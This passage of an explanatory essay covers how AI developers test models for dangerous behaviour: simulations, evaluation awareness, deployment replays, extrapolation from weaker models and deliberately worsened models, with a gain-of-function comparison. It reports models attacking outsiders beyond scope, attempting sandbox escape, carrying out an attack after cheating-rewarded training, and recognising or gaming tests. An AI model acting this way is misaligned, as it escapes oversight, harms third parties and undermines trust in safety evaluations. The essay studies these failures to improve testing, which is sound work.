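AISI met the same difficulty when it tested Astra in simulated cyber challenges for OpenAI's system card. Astra attacked outsiders or otherwise left the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not yet tell how much this had affected Astra's actions. The difference between the two figures is probably more reliable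 than either figure alone, since both sets of runs used the same imperfect simulation.

A simulation also contains only what its designers thought to include. At release, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but in the later replication, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The earlier audits had never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. After the incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to the system card for Mythos 5.1.

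Simulations built after an accident can still prevent later ones. OpenAI's *Safety alignment long horizon models* describes tests that the company built from failures it had seen while its models were in use. Models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely when they were used again. That result is better evidence that the improvement carries over to real use than any feature of the tests themselves, but it only covers kinds of failure that had already happened.

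### Whether greater realism helps

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it, Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its scenarios had to become more realistic, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). The most developed attempt at this kind of realism since then is OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It takes real past conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the earlier part of each one fixed and has the new model write what comes next, so the opening is as realistic as possible.

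OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra, while another model imitated the responses of the tools and files Astra tried to use. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. It picked the replayed one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these replays, far below the 41–51% in Apollo's tests. That fits the idea that realism reduces awareness but doesn't prove it, because Apollo's tasks also covered different subjects and gave more reason for suspicion. The replays weren't perfect either, since only 0.76% of the original records showed awareness, though those records came from a mixture of models, some of which may be less suspicious than Astra. Even perfect realism wouldn't bring the rate to zero, because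 tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test in real use too, as a commenter noted in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

OpenAI then checked whether awareness of being tested explained its main result, that Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misaligned behavior than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 versus 73). Among tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to account for the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't state still could.

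The replays are safe because the recorded world can't be harmed, but once the new model does something the old one didn't, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. The simulator then has to generate the response, and the most dangerous actions are likely to be the least familiar. Ordinary work also rarely leads to disaster, so even 54,218 replays could easily miss a catastrophic action.

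Outsiders can't easily repeat the method, since user conversations are private and developers usually can't share them, as OpenAI acknowledges. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that to confirm a measure of a test's realism, the tester needs data on how the model behaves in deployment, which is what the test was supposed to predict. OpenAI can make such comparisons after release and use them to improve the next round, but that is too late for a model that might do something irreversible on its first day.

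### Extrapolating from weaker models

A weaker model can do less damage, so a developer might run the risky test on several small models and project the trend to larger ones. This works if ability grows smoothly, but smooth improvement at each step of a task can look like a sudden jump in success at the whole task. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each.

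| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

A tester who counted only completed attacks would see almost none from the first model, even in hundreds of runs. Measuring each step separately would reveal the trend much sooner, but only if the tester knows which steps an attack needs, and a stronger model might find a route with fewer steps.

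Dispositions are harder to project. In Anthropic's replications, attempts to escape the sandbox fell from 48% for Opus 4.7 to 35% for Opus 4.8. The rate for the more capable Mythos 5 was 59%, although extending the trend would have predicted a further fall. Misconduct does not simply increase with ability either, since Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of the models it compared, never tried to escape.

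Part of the reason is training choices unrelated to size. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake and thinks leaving out those tasks probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct. If two versions of one model can differ in this way, a trend across different models is a poor guide to how the next one will behave.

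Evaluation awareness itself may be more predictable. Failure First's *Can You Catch an AI That Knows It's Being Watched* summarizes a 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues of 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, and the improvement followed a regular curve. That would help a developer forecast when a model will recognize a given test, but not what it will do then. Fable 5.1 and 5.2, successive versions of one model, responded quite differently to the same added line. Evaluation awareness can also rise quickly. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

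Weaker models are still useful for testing the equipment. They can reveal a connection that someone left open, or a task that has no solution, before a stronger model is tested. AISI's outdated approval of internet access shows the risk of relying on them for more than this.

### Making the model worse on purpose

Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to be harmful to see how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. For biology, they then trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment.

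Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered and had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. The altered version was at most slightly better in biology than other open-weight models and did not greatly advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

For an open-weight model, the retrained version is part of the real situation, because a criminal could retrain the released model in the same way. It also matters less whether the model knows it is being tested, because the researchers reward it for doing its best, though it could still hold back. But "worst case" means the worst that this team achieved. Someone with more money, better data or methods invented later might get more out of the same weights, and the developer can't take them back.

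Developers can also test a model whose dispositions they have altered. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. The result supports the idea that rewarding a model for cheating can lead to such attacks. It doesn't show how much cheating normal training would have to reward by accident to have this effect, or whether OpenAI's agents attacked for that reason.

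Researchers have also altered a model to try to reduce its awareness of being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes weakening features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of these features made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more, which suggests that awareness had been improving its results. But the altered model is not the one that customers use. The features may also serve other purposes, and a model less able to notice suspicious content might behave worse for that reason alone.

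All these experiments produce a model that behaves worse than the one under study. If gpt-oss had turned out to be highly capable in biology, OpenAI would have had a model trained and willing to help create biological threats, and a thief could have copied it. Testing it in a sealed environment protects outsiders from its actions during the test but doesn't prevent theft.

Biologists have argued about a similar trade-off for longer. In 2011, groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered bird flu viruses so they could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, said it would show which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics answered that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. The US government paused funding for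 some of this research in 2014, replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017, and ordered another pause in 2025.

The two sides' estimates of the danger differed by a factor of at least about three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier, allowing for his own laboratory's precautions, put the risk at less than once in 33 billion years. They couldn't settle the disagreement by doing the work and watching what happened, because the evidence they would be watching for was a pandemic.

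An escaped virus spreads by itself, while a developer can delete an altered model that nobody has copied. Outsiders could also retrain gpt-oss as soon as OpenAI released it, so briefly holding a dangerous version for the experiment added little to the risk of the release itself. The altered ferret viruses, by contrast, might never have arisen in nature. A developer that never releases its weights is closer to the biologists' position, since its altered copy may be the only one of its kind.

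Both experiments also used a substitute for the final test. Researchers could not test the viruses on people, so they used ferrets, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread as easily between humans. OpenAI's biology tests graded the model's answers, but did not show whether someone following those answers could make anything dangerous in a laboratory.
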